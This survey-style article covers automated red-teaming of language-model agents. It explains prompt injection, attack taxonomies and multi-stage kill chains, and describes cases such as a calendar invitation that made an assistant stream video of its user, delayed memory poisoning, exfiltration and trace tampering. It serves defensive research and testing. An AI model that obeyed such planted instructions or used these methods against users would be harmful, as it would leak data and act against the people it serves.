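# Automated red-teaming of language-model agents against multi-stage attacks

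## Language-model agents, prompt injection and automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming of language-model agents is the use of software, usually other language models, to attack an agent under controlled conditions and find its weaknesses before hostile attackers do. The term comes from security work, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. An agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools and reading their results. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, including web pages, incoming email, shared documents and code comments. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can try to steer the agent, and an attempt may involve several steps and continue after the conversation in which it began has ended.

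### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question in one pass, an agent works in a loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages. The agent parses the request (perception), looks up relevant material (retrieval), forms intermediate judgements (reasoning), breaks the goal into sub-tasks (planning), picks a tool call (action selection), carries it out (execution), reads the result (observation) and checks its own output (reflection) before starting again. Simple agents skip planning and reflection, and most of a long run consists of repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The model runs inside a scaffold, the ordinary software that supplies tools and memory and controls when the run stops.

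Many attacks go through retrieval and memory. In retrieval, the scaffold searches a document store or the web and pastes the passages it finds into the model's input. Memory holds state between steps and between sessions. It can be a buffer of the conversation so far or a database that the agent reads and writes. Both add text to the model's input that the current user didn't type. Memory can even return a note that the agent wrote in an earlier session based on an unchecked web page.

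Adding a scaffold to a language model changes the security problem considerably. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that about half of the attacks in them are specific to agents, while about two in five either carry over from the bare model or get worse once it has a scaffold. Safety training that works in a chat window does not fully carry over to a model with tools and autonomy. A successful attack also has different consequences, because an agent can take actions such as sending an email, not just produce text.

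### How data comes to act as an instruction

At each step, the model receives a context, which *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) writes as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt s contains the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, memory and messages from other agents. The model should follow s and u and use d only as information. An attacker achieves a prompt injection by placing text x in one of these segments and getting the model to follow x as an instruction, against the intent of s or u.

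Nothing in a language model enforces the separation between trusted instructions and untrusted input. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it. Developers were building applications by joining a trusted prompt and untrusted input into a single string, and Willison compared the attack to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database engine separately, so the engine never reads the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

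The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has come to much the same view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published there in December 2025, David C points out that a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. For example, if a candidate hides a request for approval in a CV that a recruiter's system asks a model to score, the model may act on the request even though the recruiter regards it as data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

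Developers also try to draw the boundary by wrapping each part of the context in role tags. They train models to give system text more authority than user text, and to use information from tool results without obeying instructions in them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these tags internally to distinguish roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to tell the roles apart. Since the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. On average, the probes assigned the model's own reasoning to the reasoning role with 85% probability when the tags were correct, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when the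 whole conversation was wrapped in user tags.

The text's style therefore had more influence than its label. Results were similar in other models when text in a user's style appeared inside tool tags, as it does in a web-page injection. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest level of confusion measured by the probes to 70% at the highest. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the model only weakly representing the boundary set by the developer's template.

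### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types input meant to make the application misbehave. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced *indirect* injection, in which the attacker targets the user by planting text in material the application is likely to retrieve, without ever interacting with the application directly. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and other systems. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can reach every user whose application fetches it.

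People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions, in which jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only when trusted and untrusted text are joined.

Not all papers distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking in this way. Brodt and colleagues treat them as successive steps, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the context and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal to act on it. They count injection as complete once the text has arrived, whether or not the model obeys. Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections, namely those in which a user's message imitates a more privileged role. Brodt and colleagues' ordering is more useful for agents because it shows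 when jailbreaking is unnecessary. Agents routinely forward files and post links. If a planted request asks for no more than that, the only thing wrong with it is who wrote it, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse.

### The parts of an automated test

People can test agents effectively by hand. Ye and colleagues note that human red-teamers routinely reach success rates of 100% against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. But *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists the usual drawbacks of manual testing: it is slow, needs skilled staff, varies from tester to tester and cannot keep up with systems that change often. Automation is attractive mainly because a team can repeat the same test many times and run it again on new models.

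Damianakis and Psounis follow one case through their tool, AUTOPI. The case comes from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office and Slack environments. In the simulation, a user asks the agent to summarise an article that Bob has posted and send the summary to Alice. An attacker has planted a request in the article's web page to get the agent to send Alice a phishing link.

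The *scenario* consists of the user's task, the attacker's goal and a rule for success. Here the rule is a program that checks the simulated environment after the run to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The *target* is the agent under test. An *attacker model*, which Damianakis and Psounis call the generator, receives the task and the goal and writes a *payload*, the text meant to change the target's behaviour. In this case the payload is one short line. The tool inserts the line into the article, runs the agent once from start to finish, and uses the program to check whether the attack succeeded.

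If an attempt fails, a *judge* can diagnose why. In AUTOPI, the judge is a language model that reads a condensed record of the run, picks from a fixed list of failure types (for example, the agent treated the line as data or flagged it as out of place) and adds one factual sentence. It is instructed to leave the remedy to the attacker model. The field also uses "judge" for whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, and a given tool may or may not combine the two jobs. In the published run, the agent sent the link on the seventh attempt, before AUTOPI had used its judge.

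The remaining part is the *attempt budget*, the number of tries the attacker gets per scenario. AUTOPI's main configurations allow between 133 and 601. A success rate means little without this number. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic has since superseded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the model, its surroundings and the number of attempts. ASR@k, the share of scenarios broken at least once within k attempts, makes the last of these explicit.

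### What the attacker can see, and whether it adapts

Security researchers grade attackers by their access to the target, and Shahriar and colleagues give the conventional scale. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the system prompt or the format of the tool calls. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights or its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. This scale leaves out which of an agent's inputs and components the attacker can influence. The attacker may be able to publish a page that the agent will retrieve, write to the agent's memory, control one of its tools or send messages to the other agents it works with.

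The labels "black-box" and "white-box" cover different levels of access in different papers. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) is black-box and learns only whether each injection succeeded. AUTOPI's attacker is also black-box, but it reads the record of the agent's tool calls and replies and knows what the user asked for. Damianakis and Psounis call this setting deliberately permissive and warn that their numbers favour the attacker and do not estimate real-world risk. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box" for an attacker who can see the agent's internal reasoning, which is much less access than the term conventionally means.

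Greater access to a model does not necessarily make an attack more effective. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted two jailbreaking methods to prompt injection and compared them on AgentDojo. TAP, a black-box search, did substantially better than GCG, which uses the target's gradients. Injections optimised on smaller open models also failed to transfer to GPT-5, so querying the actual target seems to help more than having full access to a substitute model. The paper compared only two methods, but Shahriar and colleagues likewise found that most attacks in the literature succeed with black-box access.

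The other distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A *static attack* uses the same payload however the target responds, while an *adaptive attack* revises the payload based on earlier responses. Static attacks are easy to run and repeat, so early benchmarks included a small set of them, but a model can learn the set. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores a planted command because it treats the text as tool output from one that refuses because the command resembles an attack from its training. Both models pass a static test, but only the first should resist new attacks.

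AgentDojo's standard fixed payload succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5, while AUTOPI succeeded in more than 70% of the benchmark's scenarios. Part of that difference is due to budget, since the fixed payload had one attempt and AUTOPI's adaptive search had hundreds. But Damianakis and Psounis also cite a test of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

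### Failures that take several steps

AUTOPI is adaptive, but each of its attacks is a single step. It may try a scenario five hundred times, each time inserting a line where the benchmark specifies and checking whether the agent follows it. Jiang and colleagues built AgentLAB, with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, for attacks that unfold *within* a run, where the attacker can write each step after seeing how the agent responded to the last. In one family, a shopping agent has instructions to prefer cheap products, but the product descriptions and search results it reads each nudge it slightly towards another aim, such as buying a particular brand. No single description looks like an attack, and a test that showed the agent only one and checked its next action would probably record a pass. Other families split a harmful task into tool calls that are individually harmless, or plant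 a false memory in one phase and exploit it in a later one.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compares shorter and longer tests on the same 180 scenarios, changing only the number of turns and keeping the target, attacker set-up and criteria the same. With up to four turns, 43.3% of the episodes ended unsafely, and with up to ten, 49.4%. The net difference of about eleven scenarios is modest, and some rise is expected when an attacker gets more turns. The increase was much larger in the category for instability over long runs, from 62.9% to 80.0%, where one would expect to see errors that build on one another.

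*AgentCanary* (2026) spreads its attacks over several sessions as a series of seemingly benign operations. Most models did badly, and the only harder setting in the benchmark was the poisoning of "skills", the reusable instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs. Many of the agents handled an isolated unsafe instruction far better than a gradual attack in which every step was plausible.

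*AgentDoG2* (2026) points out that in a long task, the attack surface depends on what the agent has already done, including which pages it opened, which skills it loaded and what it wrote to memory. A tester therefore cannot list all the places to put a payload before the run begins, whereas a tester who examines a single prompt knows in advance where the hostile text will be.

Such attacks also occur outside benchmarks. Brodt and colleagues examined thirty-six studies and incidents affecting production systems and classified each by the stages of a kill chain, which models an attack as a series of steps where a defender might stop it. In the abstract they report at least twenty-one attacks that pass through four or more stages, but in the introduction they report at least fifteen. Even fifteen is a large share of the thirty-six, and testing only the first stage would provide little information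 about the later ones.

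## How attack techniques are classified

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise an inbox, and one email tells the assistant to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address. There are at least four ways to describe this attack. Its *construction* is how the attacker wrote the text, here as an undisguised command. Its *delivery* is how the text reached the agent, here in an incoming email. Its *goal* is what the attacker wants the agent to do, and its *harm* is what follows if the agent does it, which could range from mild embarrassment to the leak of a merger. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The attacker could put the same command in a calendar invitation, or keep the email and ask the assistant to delete the notes.

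Attack taxonomies differ mainly in which property they sort attacks by. In automated testing, this choice determines when two successful attacks count as the same one. A tool that breaks an agent with forty different emails may have found forty weaknesses or only one, depending on the taxonomy.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a companion to their AUTOPI paper, extracted 1,488 categories from 44 published schemes for classifying prompt injection and jailbreaking. Of these, 779 describe, at least in part, how an attack is constructed. The other 709 describe other properties, such as the attacker's goal, route or level of access, and many schemes mix several of these. Johann Rehberger's 2024 scheme groups real exploits mainly by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1* describes a scheme for professional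 testers with four separate lists: what the attacker wants, how the text manipulates the model, how it gets past filters and where it enters the system.

### PIATLAS: six decisions, six classes

PIATLAS, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis propose, classifies attacks only by how they are constructed. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. Their answer rests on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. The model has to read the text, identify its source, and recognise it as an instruction that ranks above or below its other instructions. It also has to decide whether there is good reason to comply, whether the request suits the situation, and what form the answer should take. Each of these six steps depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class. The counts below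 are for the version that AUTOPI uses.

| Class | Decision it acts on | Why it can work | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Whether the text is an instruction, and how it ranks | Models learn to follow instructions and separate them poorly from data | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | Who the text comes from | Models learn to trust the format of a conversation | 5 | 14 |
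| Obfuscation | How to read the text | Models can read forms of text that filters do not check | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | Whether there is good reason to comply | Models pick up human responses to social pressure, and training makes them helpful | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | What situation or role the request belongs to | Compliance depends on the assistant role, and models are good at role-play | 4 | 13 |
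| Output coercion | What form the response takes | Models learn fixed response formats and tend to continue what they have begun | 3 | 18 |

The taxonomy has 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A technique is one way of changing the part of the text that defines its class, and a sub-technique is a recognisable form of that technique. A single criterion separates the techniques within each class. Social engineering techniques, for example, differ by the persuasion principle the text invokes, and structural spoofing techniques by the trusted element it imitates. The published listing has 131 sub-techniques and gives none for one of the techniques. Damianakis and Psounis added an entry for that technique because AUTOPI works through the taxonomy one sub-technique at a time and would otherwise have skipped it.

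The six decisions describe a model's behaviour, not its architecture, though some interpretability research fits them. Ye and colleagues found that models recognise roles more by style than by tags, which is relevant to the decision about the source. Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence that models represent refusal separately from the judgement that a request is harmful. This may help explain why output coercion works, since an attacker could then suppress the refusal without changing the judgement. The classes also help defenders, because each calls for a different defence. Decoding text before filtering it should help against obfuscation, but it will do little against a persuasive lie in plain English.

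Several classes appear to overlap, so Damianakis and Psounis give rules for telling them apart. Social engineering includes claiming authority in ordinary prose, claiming a role for the writer, and arguing the model out of a refusal. Claiming authority through fake formatting is structural spoofing, giving the model a new role is scenario framing, and simply forbidding a refusal is output coercion. Annotators apply these rules to pieces of an attack's text, so one attack can belong to several classes. In the labelled benchmarks, the median attack template combines two classes and three techniques.

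Instruction manipulation, one of the six classes, does little to distinguish attacks. Every injection contains an instruction, so a plain command belongs to this class by default, and the class appears in 99% of the injection templates. Most of the useful distinctions come from the other five classes and from the techniques within instruction manipulation.

For multi-stage attacks, the bigger limitation of PIATLAS is that Damianakis and Psounis deliberately exclude delivery, goal and the method the attacker used to find the text. They count the order of turns in a conversation as delivery and label each turn separately. They also treat a poisoned memory as a new channel for familiar constructions. This is consistent, but it means that identical text gets the same label whether an agent obeys it at once or stores it and obeys it days later.

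### LAAF: 49 techniques in six categories

*LAAF* (Atta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy for a delayed attack called logic-layer prompt control injection. The attacker stores a payload, usually disguised, in an agent's memory or in a document index, where it stays dormant until some condition holds. The "logic layer" is the memory stores, retrieval systems and tool connections around the model. The taxonomy is part of a testing tool, also called LAAF, that attacks an agent one stage at a time.

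| Category | Techniques | What the techniques do | What the category sorts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 11 | Rewrite the payload in a form that plain-text filters miss | Construction |
| Structural | 8 | Put the payload in parts of a document that indexing software takes in unchecked | Construction and delivery |
| Semantic | 8 | Present the payload in plain language as a priority instruction | Construction |
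| Layered | 5 | Stack techniques from several other categories | Combination |
| Trigger/timing | 12 | Set the condition under which the payload takes effect | Timing |
| Exfiltration | 5 | Get data out to the attacker | Goal |

The last column shows that LAAF's categories overlap. Every attack has a construction, a time at which it takes effect and a goal, but LAAF lists these as if they were alternatives. A disguised payload that waits for a particular word and then leaks a document belongs to all three of encoding, trigger/timing and exfiltration. The layered category doesn't solve this, because it contains five specific combinations and no general way to record others. Individual techniques overlap too. Three of the eleven encoding techniques apply one encoding on top of another, and one exfiltration technique relies on a compliance pretext that also appears in the semantic category.

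The list mixes goals, timing and wording, which makes comparisons between categories hard to interpret. Exfiltration is a goal and encoding is a disguise, so if exfiltration had a higher success rate, a defender could not tell which of the two had made the difference. The mixture is less of a problem for a tester choosing techniques from the list, because planning an attack in stages requires ideas about all three. Atta and colleagues assign each category to the stages where it is most useful.

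### Why 2,822,400 payloads are not 2,822,400 weaknesses

Atta and colleagues calculate that LAAF can produce at most 2,822,400 unique payloads, using the formula

|P| = T × V × I × S = 49 × 5 × 1,920 × 6.

T is the number of techniques and V is the number of variants of each, which together give 245 ways to build a payload. I is the number of instructions, which is 1,920 because the tool combines 96 basic instructions with 20 "context modifiers". Multiplying 245 by 1,920 gives 470,400. S is the number of stages in LAAF's model of an attack, which is six, and multiplying by that gives 2,822,400.

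The arithmetic is right, and Atta and colleagues call the figure a theoretical maximum. But "unique" here means only that no two payloads are exactly the same. The tool computes a digital fingerprint of each payload and discards any whose fingerprint it has already seen, so it keeps both of two payloads that differ by a single word.

Each technique therefore contributes 5 × 1,920 × 6 = 57,600 payloads to the total. If an agent resists 48 of the techniques but always gives in to the remaining one, whatever the wording, a complete test would record 57,600 successes from one weakness. Adding another 20 context modifiers would double the total to more than 5.6 million without adding a new kind of attack. All 49 techniques might also succeed because of one fault, if an agent obeys whatever it finds in a retrieved document.

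The formula also assumes that every technique makes sense with every instruction at every stage. This seems not to hold, since LAAF's summary links encoding mainly to one of the six stages and exfiltration to three.

The same inflation occurs in ordinary benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis found that Agent Security Bench's 2,000 attack templates come from combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and use only two of the six PIATLAS classes. Having many payloads may still help check whether a result holds when the attack is reworded, but the count is a poor guide to how many different techniques a tester has tried. In any case, LAAF's published runs sent each platform no more than 600 payloads.

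### ASPIRE: consequence, method and environment

PIATLAS and LAAF both start from lists that are the same for every target. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, start from the agent. ASPIRE is a red-teaming tool, developed mainly at Google, that looks for ways in which untrusted content can lead a particular agent to an unwanted action. It describes each test as a triple

z = (C, M, E),

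where C is the consequence the attacker wants, M is the method of injection and E is the environment, meaning the place where the planted text sits.

Before it runs any attack, ASPIRE examines the agent's role, its tools and the sources it reads to list candidate consequences, environments and methods. It bases the consequences on tools that can change something, state that the agent stores and private information that the agent might reveal. The environments are sources that outsiders can write to, such as a mailbox or a calendar. The methods include common manipulation tactics and others that ASPIRE devises for that agent.

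In an example from He and colleagues, the consequence is an unauthorised email, the method is to disguise the request as an action item, and the environment is a calendar event. Once ASPIRE has chosen this triple, a separate component writes the payload and an innocent user request that will lead the agent to read the event, such as "review my schedule and handle any follow-ups". The test succeeds only if the agent sends the email and the record of the run links that action to the planted text. This last condition guards against crediting the attacker with something the agent would have done anyway.

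He and colleagues count distinct triples, so fifty wordings of the same calendar attack count once. This removes the kind of inflation seen in LAAF's total, but the count can still be inflated in another way. An agent that obeys any action item in a calendar and has tools for email, files and payments could produce three triples from what is arguably one fault. The agent's developer may still want all three, because a leaked file and a fraudulent payment do different harm and may need different safeguards.

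Comparing agents is harder because an agent with more tools offers more possible consequences, and some of the methods exist only for that agent. Eighty triples in one agent and forty in another therefore don't show which agent is weaker. Damianakis and Psounis make the related complaint that coverage based on partly target-specific strategies cannot be compared across red-teaming methods. ASPIRE's classification probably best suits a developer who tests one agent repeatedly.

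### Four public schemes and what they are for

Developers and security teams are more likely to know the schemes from OWASP, MITRE, NIST and Microsoft. None of the four is meant mainly to help a machine choose which attack to try next.

OWASP is an open community that publishes lists of common software security risks. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications sets priorities for people who build and protect agents, and the current 2026 edition appeared in December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, describes the entries as the ten most critical risks. They include Agent Goal Hijack, Memory & Context Poisoning and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list draws on real incidents rather than theory. OWASP's older Top 10 for applications built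 on language models ranks prompt injection first. The August 2026 edition of that list describes injections by where they enter, how they spread and how the attacker encodes them. The ways of spreading include attacks that take several steps, cross sessions through memory or copy themselves from agent to agent.

*ATLAS* (2026), published by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues what attackers do to AI systems. It groups techniques under *tactics*, the attacker's immediate aims, such as gaining access to a model. This makes it close to a stage model, and it is well suited to reconstructing an incident. In February, MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. Mapping the flow of the attacks let the team look for the techniques that attackers depended on, where a defence would do most good. MITRE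 updates the catalogue often, and Damianakis and Psounis used the August 2026 release.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the American standards agency, covers attacks on machine learning in general, including attacks on language models. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language. Its taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The latest edition dates from March 2025.

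Microsoft's taxonomy classifies failures rather than attacks. It is meant to help security professionals and machine-learning engineers think through how a system might fail while they are designing it (*New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). Version 1.0 separated failures that are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from older problems that agents make worse, such as memory poisoning. Version 2.0, announced in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), adds seven failure modes, including goal hijacking and supply-chain compromise, according to Feedbagel's summary, *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy*.

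### One attack in several schemes

The table shows how differently these schemes describe the email that asks for the meeting notes. It also includes a delayed version, in which the email gets the assistant to save the request in its memory and carry it out a week later. The ATLAS entries and the PIATLAS class come from Damianakis and Psounis, and the other placements follow from the categories' names and definitions.

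| Scheme | Immediate version | What the delay adds |
|---|---|---|
| PIATLAS | Instruction manipulation | Nothing at class level |
| LAAF | Exfiltration | Trigger/timing |
| ASPIRE | Unauthorised email, by direct request, from the mailbox | A second consequence, the change to memory |
| OWASP (agentic list) | Agent Goal Hijack | Memory & Context Poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through a tool | Poisoning of the agent's memory |
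| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection, its name for the indirect kind | Memory poisoning |

These descriptions are compatible because they record different facts about the attack, but knowing one isn't enough to work out the others. LAAF has no category for the plain wording of the request, because its construction categories all involve disguise or special placement. PIATLAS can classify the wording precisely but doesn't cover the week in between.

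If an attacker rewords a request to look like a notice from the email system, its PIATLAS classification gains structural spoofing, but its entry in OWASP's agentic list stays the same because the risk to the user hasn't changed. A team that tracked its tests only against OWASP's list could therefore keep rerunning one attack construction and believe it was testing goal hijacking thoroughly.

### Overlap, gaps and ageing

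The strongest evidence about overlap concerns PIATLAS. A language model labelled 8,663 attack templates, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the two was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. So it seems possible to apply the rules consistently. But the only human annotator helped design the taxonomy, so the result can't show whether an outsider would assign the same labels.

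Damianakis and Psounis also tried to recover the classes without using labels. They used a text-embedding model to represent how each template was built as a point in space, then grouped nearby points into clusters. The clusters agreed with the PIATLAS labels better than grouping by benchmark did (0.51 against 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 98% of the time if they used the same techniques, and 39% of the time if they didn't. But templates from different benchmarks almost never shared a cluster, even when they used identical techniques (0.3% of pairs, against about 15% for random pairs). The embedding evidently captured each benchmark's typical wording as well as how its templates were built. This test therefore gives the classes only modest support, though they may still be the right ones.

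Overlap in the public lists often comes from listing causes alongside effects. For example, a poisoned memory can hijack an agent's goal, so one attack falls under two OWASP entries. This is harmless in a list of priorities, since a team should guard against both, but it is a problem when someone measures a test's coverage by counting entries.

Damianakis and Psounis looked for gaps by trying to place all 1,488 categories from the 44 earlier schemes in their taxonomy, and found none that needed a seventh class. The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because any category that isn't about construction is placed outside the taxonomy and can't count against it. They call the result evidence, not proof, and admit that other numbers of classes are possible. For instance, merging social engineering with scenario framing would lose only the difference between a reason to comply and a changed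 situation. They also state in advance that a new class would have to work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, resist being reduced to a technique of an existing class, appear in at least three independent public sources, and need its own kind of defence.

Of the 29 other schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in most detail, only eight have a category for structural spoofing. ATLAS has one, but NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's list for language-model applications do not. Yet Damianakis and Psounis found structural spoofing in 76% of the templates they sampled from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. This is only one competition, but a tester who planned from the NIST or OWASP scheme could have missed one of its most common attack constructions.

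PIATLAS has the opposite gap. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents, and none needed more than three classes. In many of them the wording was plain and the clever part was the delivery, such as text that the agent could read but a human reviewer could not see. A test that varied only the construction would have missed what made those attacks work. Atta and colleagues note that LAAF does not cover payloads in images or attacks that spread between agents, and only partly covers poisoned tool descriptions. It also has no category for payloads that enter memory when an agent summarises an earlier conversation, although they note that deployed agents commonly do this to save space.

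All of these schemes become outdated, some quickly. ATLAS had no techniques specific to agents until the security company Zenity worked with MITRE to add the first 14. Microsoft added seven failure modes to its taxonomy after about a year. Executive Offense reports that the Arcanum taxonomy grew from 107 entries to 172 in a single release, with 41 new techniques for attacks such as multi-turn and agentic ones. NIST's edition has not changed since March 2025. That stability helps people who write standards, but the edition leaves out more than a year of attacks on agents.

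As a taxonomy grows, the same test results cover a smaller share of it. A tool that succeeds with 60 entries covers 56% of the older Arcanum list but 35% of the newer one. Researchers therefore need to state which version of a taxonomy they used, even when the difference is as small as 131 sub-techniques versus 132. Stable codes also help. Damianakis and Psounis never reuse a code for a different technique, and they leave a gap in the numbering when they remove an entry.

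### What an automated tester needs from a taxonomy

AUTOPI reads its taxonomy from a file, so another taxonomy can replace PIATLAS if it meets four requirements set by Damianakis and Psounis. It must have three levels, with a name and an identifier for every entry. Each sub-technique must have a definition, because the attacker model receives no other information about it except, sometimes, an example. Every entry must describe how to build the text, so that the attacker model can change the construction while keeping the goal fixed. The entries must not overlap, so that each success counts towards the right one.

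The OWASP, NIST and Microsoft schemes would fail the third requirement. An entry such as Agent Goal Hijack names an outcome, so an attacker model given only that name would have to come up with the method. LAAF's entries are concrete enough that its own tool generates payloads from them, but many overlap, and using the exfiltration techniques would change the attack's goal as well as its construction. ASPIRE's triples specify tests well, but they come from the target, so there is no fixed list to load.

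These requirements suit a tool that varies one piece of text and leaves the delivery to the benchmark. Multi-stage attacks need more information, including where the text was stored, what triggered it and which earlier action made it possible. Putting all of that into a list of constructions would be a mistake, as LAAF's overlaps show. PIATLAS's accompanying collection of attack texts already records delivery in a separate field, and a tester could record timing and goal the same way. Two attacks with the same construction could then count as different tests if one was delayed by a week.

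## How a multi-stage attack is divided into steps

Security researchers use stage models to describe how far an attack got, whereas a taxonomy of constructions describes what the attacker wrote. The best-known stage model is the "cyber kill chain", which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 for intrusions into computer networks. Brodt and colleagues adapted it to language models in January 2026 as the promptware kill chain. *Promptware* is their word for prompts that work like malware by abusing the permissions of the application that reads them.

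### The seven stages of the promptware kill chain

In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on Google Assistant, "Invitation Is All You Need", that passes through five of the seven stages. According to Brodt and colleagues in *Lawfare*, the researchers wrote instructions into the title of a calendar invitation. The assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming meetings (*initial access*). The instructions delayed the tool call until a later turn, which bypassed the assistant's restrictions (*privilege escalation*). The invitation stayed in the calendar, where the assistant could read it again (*persistence*). The assistant then opened Zoom, a separate application (*lateral movement*), and streamed video of the user (*actions on objective*). The attack did not include *reconnaissance* or *command and control*.

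The last column below counts the entries for each stage in Brodt and colleagues' table of 36 incidents and demonstrations.

| Stage | What it achieves | What it depends on | Incidents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets the attacker's text into the model's context | Nothing earlier | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model to do what its training or system prompt forbids | Initial access; unnecessary if the model would comply anyway | 33 |
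| Reconnaissance | Finds out what tools, files and channels the application has | Initial access; unnecessary if the attacker already knows | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps the instructions alive beyond one model call | Initial access; optional | 17 |
| Command and control | Lets the attacker send new instructions later | Persistence, and an application that fetches content from the internet | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Spreads the attack to other agents, applications or users | Shared channels or broad permissions; optional | 11 |
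| Actions on objective | Does the harm, such as theft, fraud or running hostile code | The application's own permissions | 36 |

Apart from the need for initial access, the only strict dependency is that command and control requires persistence, because an attacker can't keep steering an agent if the attack lasts for only one reply. The other middle stages are optional, and three of the 36 incidents went straight from initial access to the harmful result.

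In this model, reconnaissance is the step in which the planted text gets the agent to report what it can reach, so that an attack written for no particular application can adapt to the one it lands in. This step is rare because most published attacks have a known target, and their designers worked out beforehand what the agent could reach.

Running hostile code is a final stage that can also start a new chain. In two incidents, an agent ran the attacker's code, and ordinary malware then handled remote control of the machine. Brodt and colleagues count only three stages in these attacks because the rest of each intrusion happened outside the language model.

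The order of the stages is also flexible. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run them at the same time, and they offer the model as an aid to thinking. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further and treats the kill chain as an optional way to view an attack. It maps the components of an injection to the stages many-to-many and advises against forcing an attack into a sequence.

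### The LPCI lifecycle

*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) divides LPCI, the delayed attack that LAAF tests for, into six stages. Several of the same researchers rearranged these stages in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025).

| Position | Promptware kill chain | LPCI lifecycle | Rearranged LPCI lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
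| 1 | Initial access | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| 2 | Privilege escalation | Logic-layer injection | Payload injection |
| 3 | Reconnaissance | Trigger execution | Storage and persistence |
| 4 | Persistence | Persistence or reuse | Dormancy |
| 5 | Command and control | Evasion and obfuscation | Activation and execution |
| 6 | Lateral movement | Trace tampering | Evasion and trace tampering |
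| 7 | Actions on objective | – | – |

Reconnaissance comes first in LPCI, as in the Lockheed Martin model, because the attacker does it from outside by probing how the system frames instructions and roles. Defenders would have to look for this probing in odd questions from a user, whereas reconnaissance in the promptware sense might show up as an agent listing its own tools halfway through summarising a web page.

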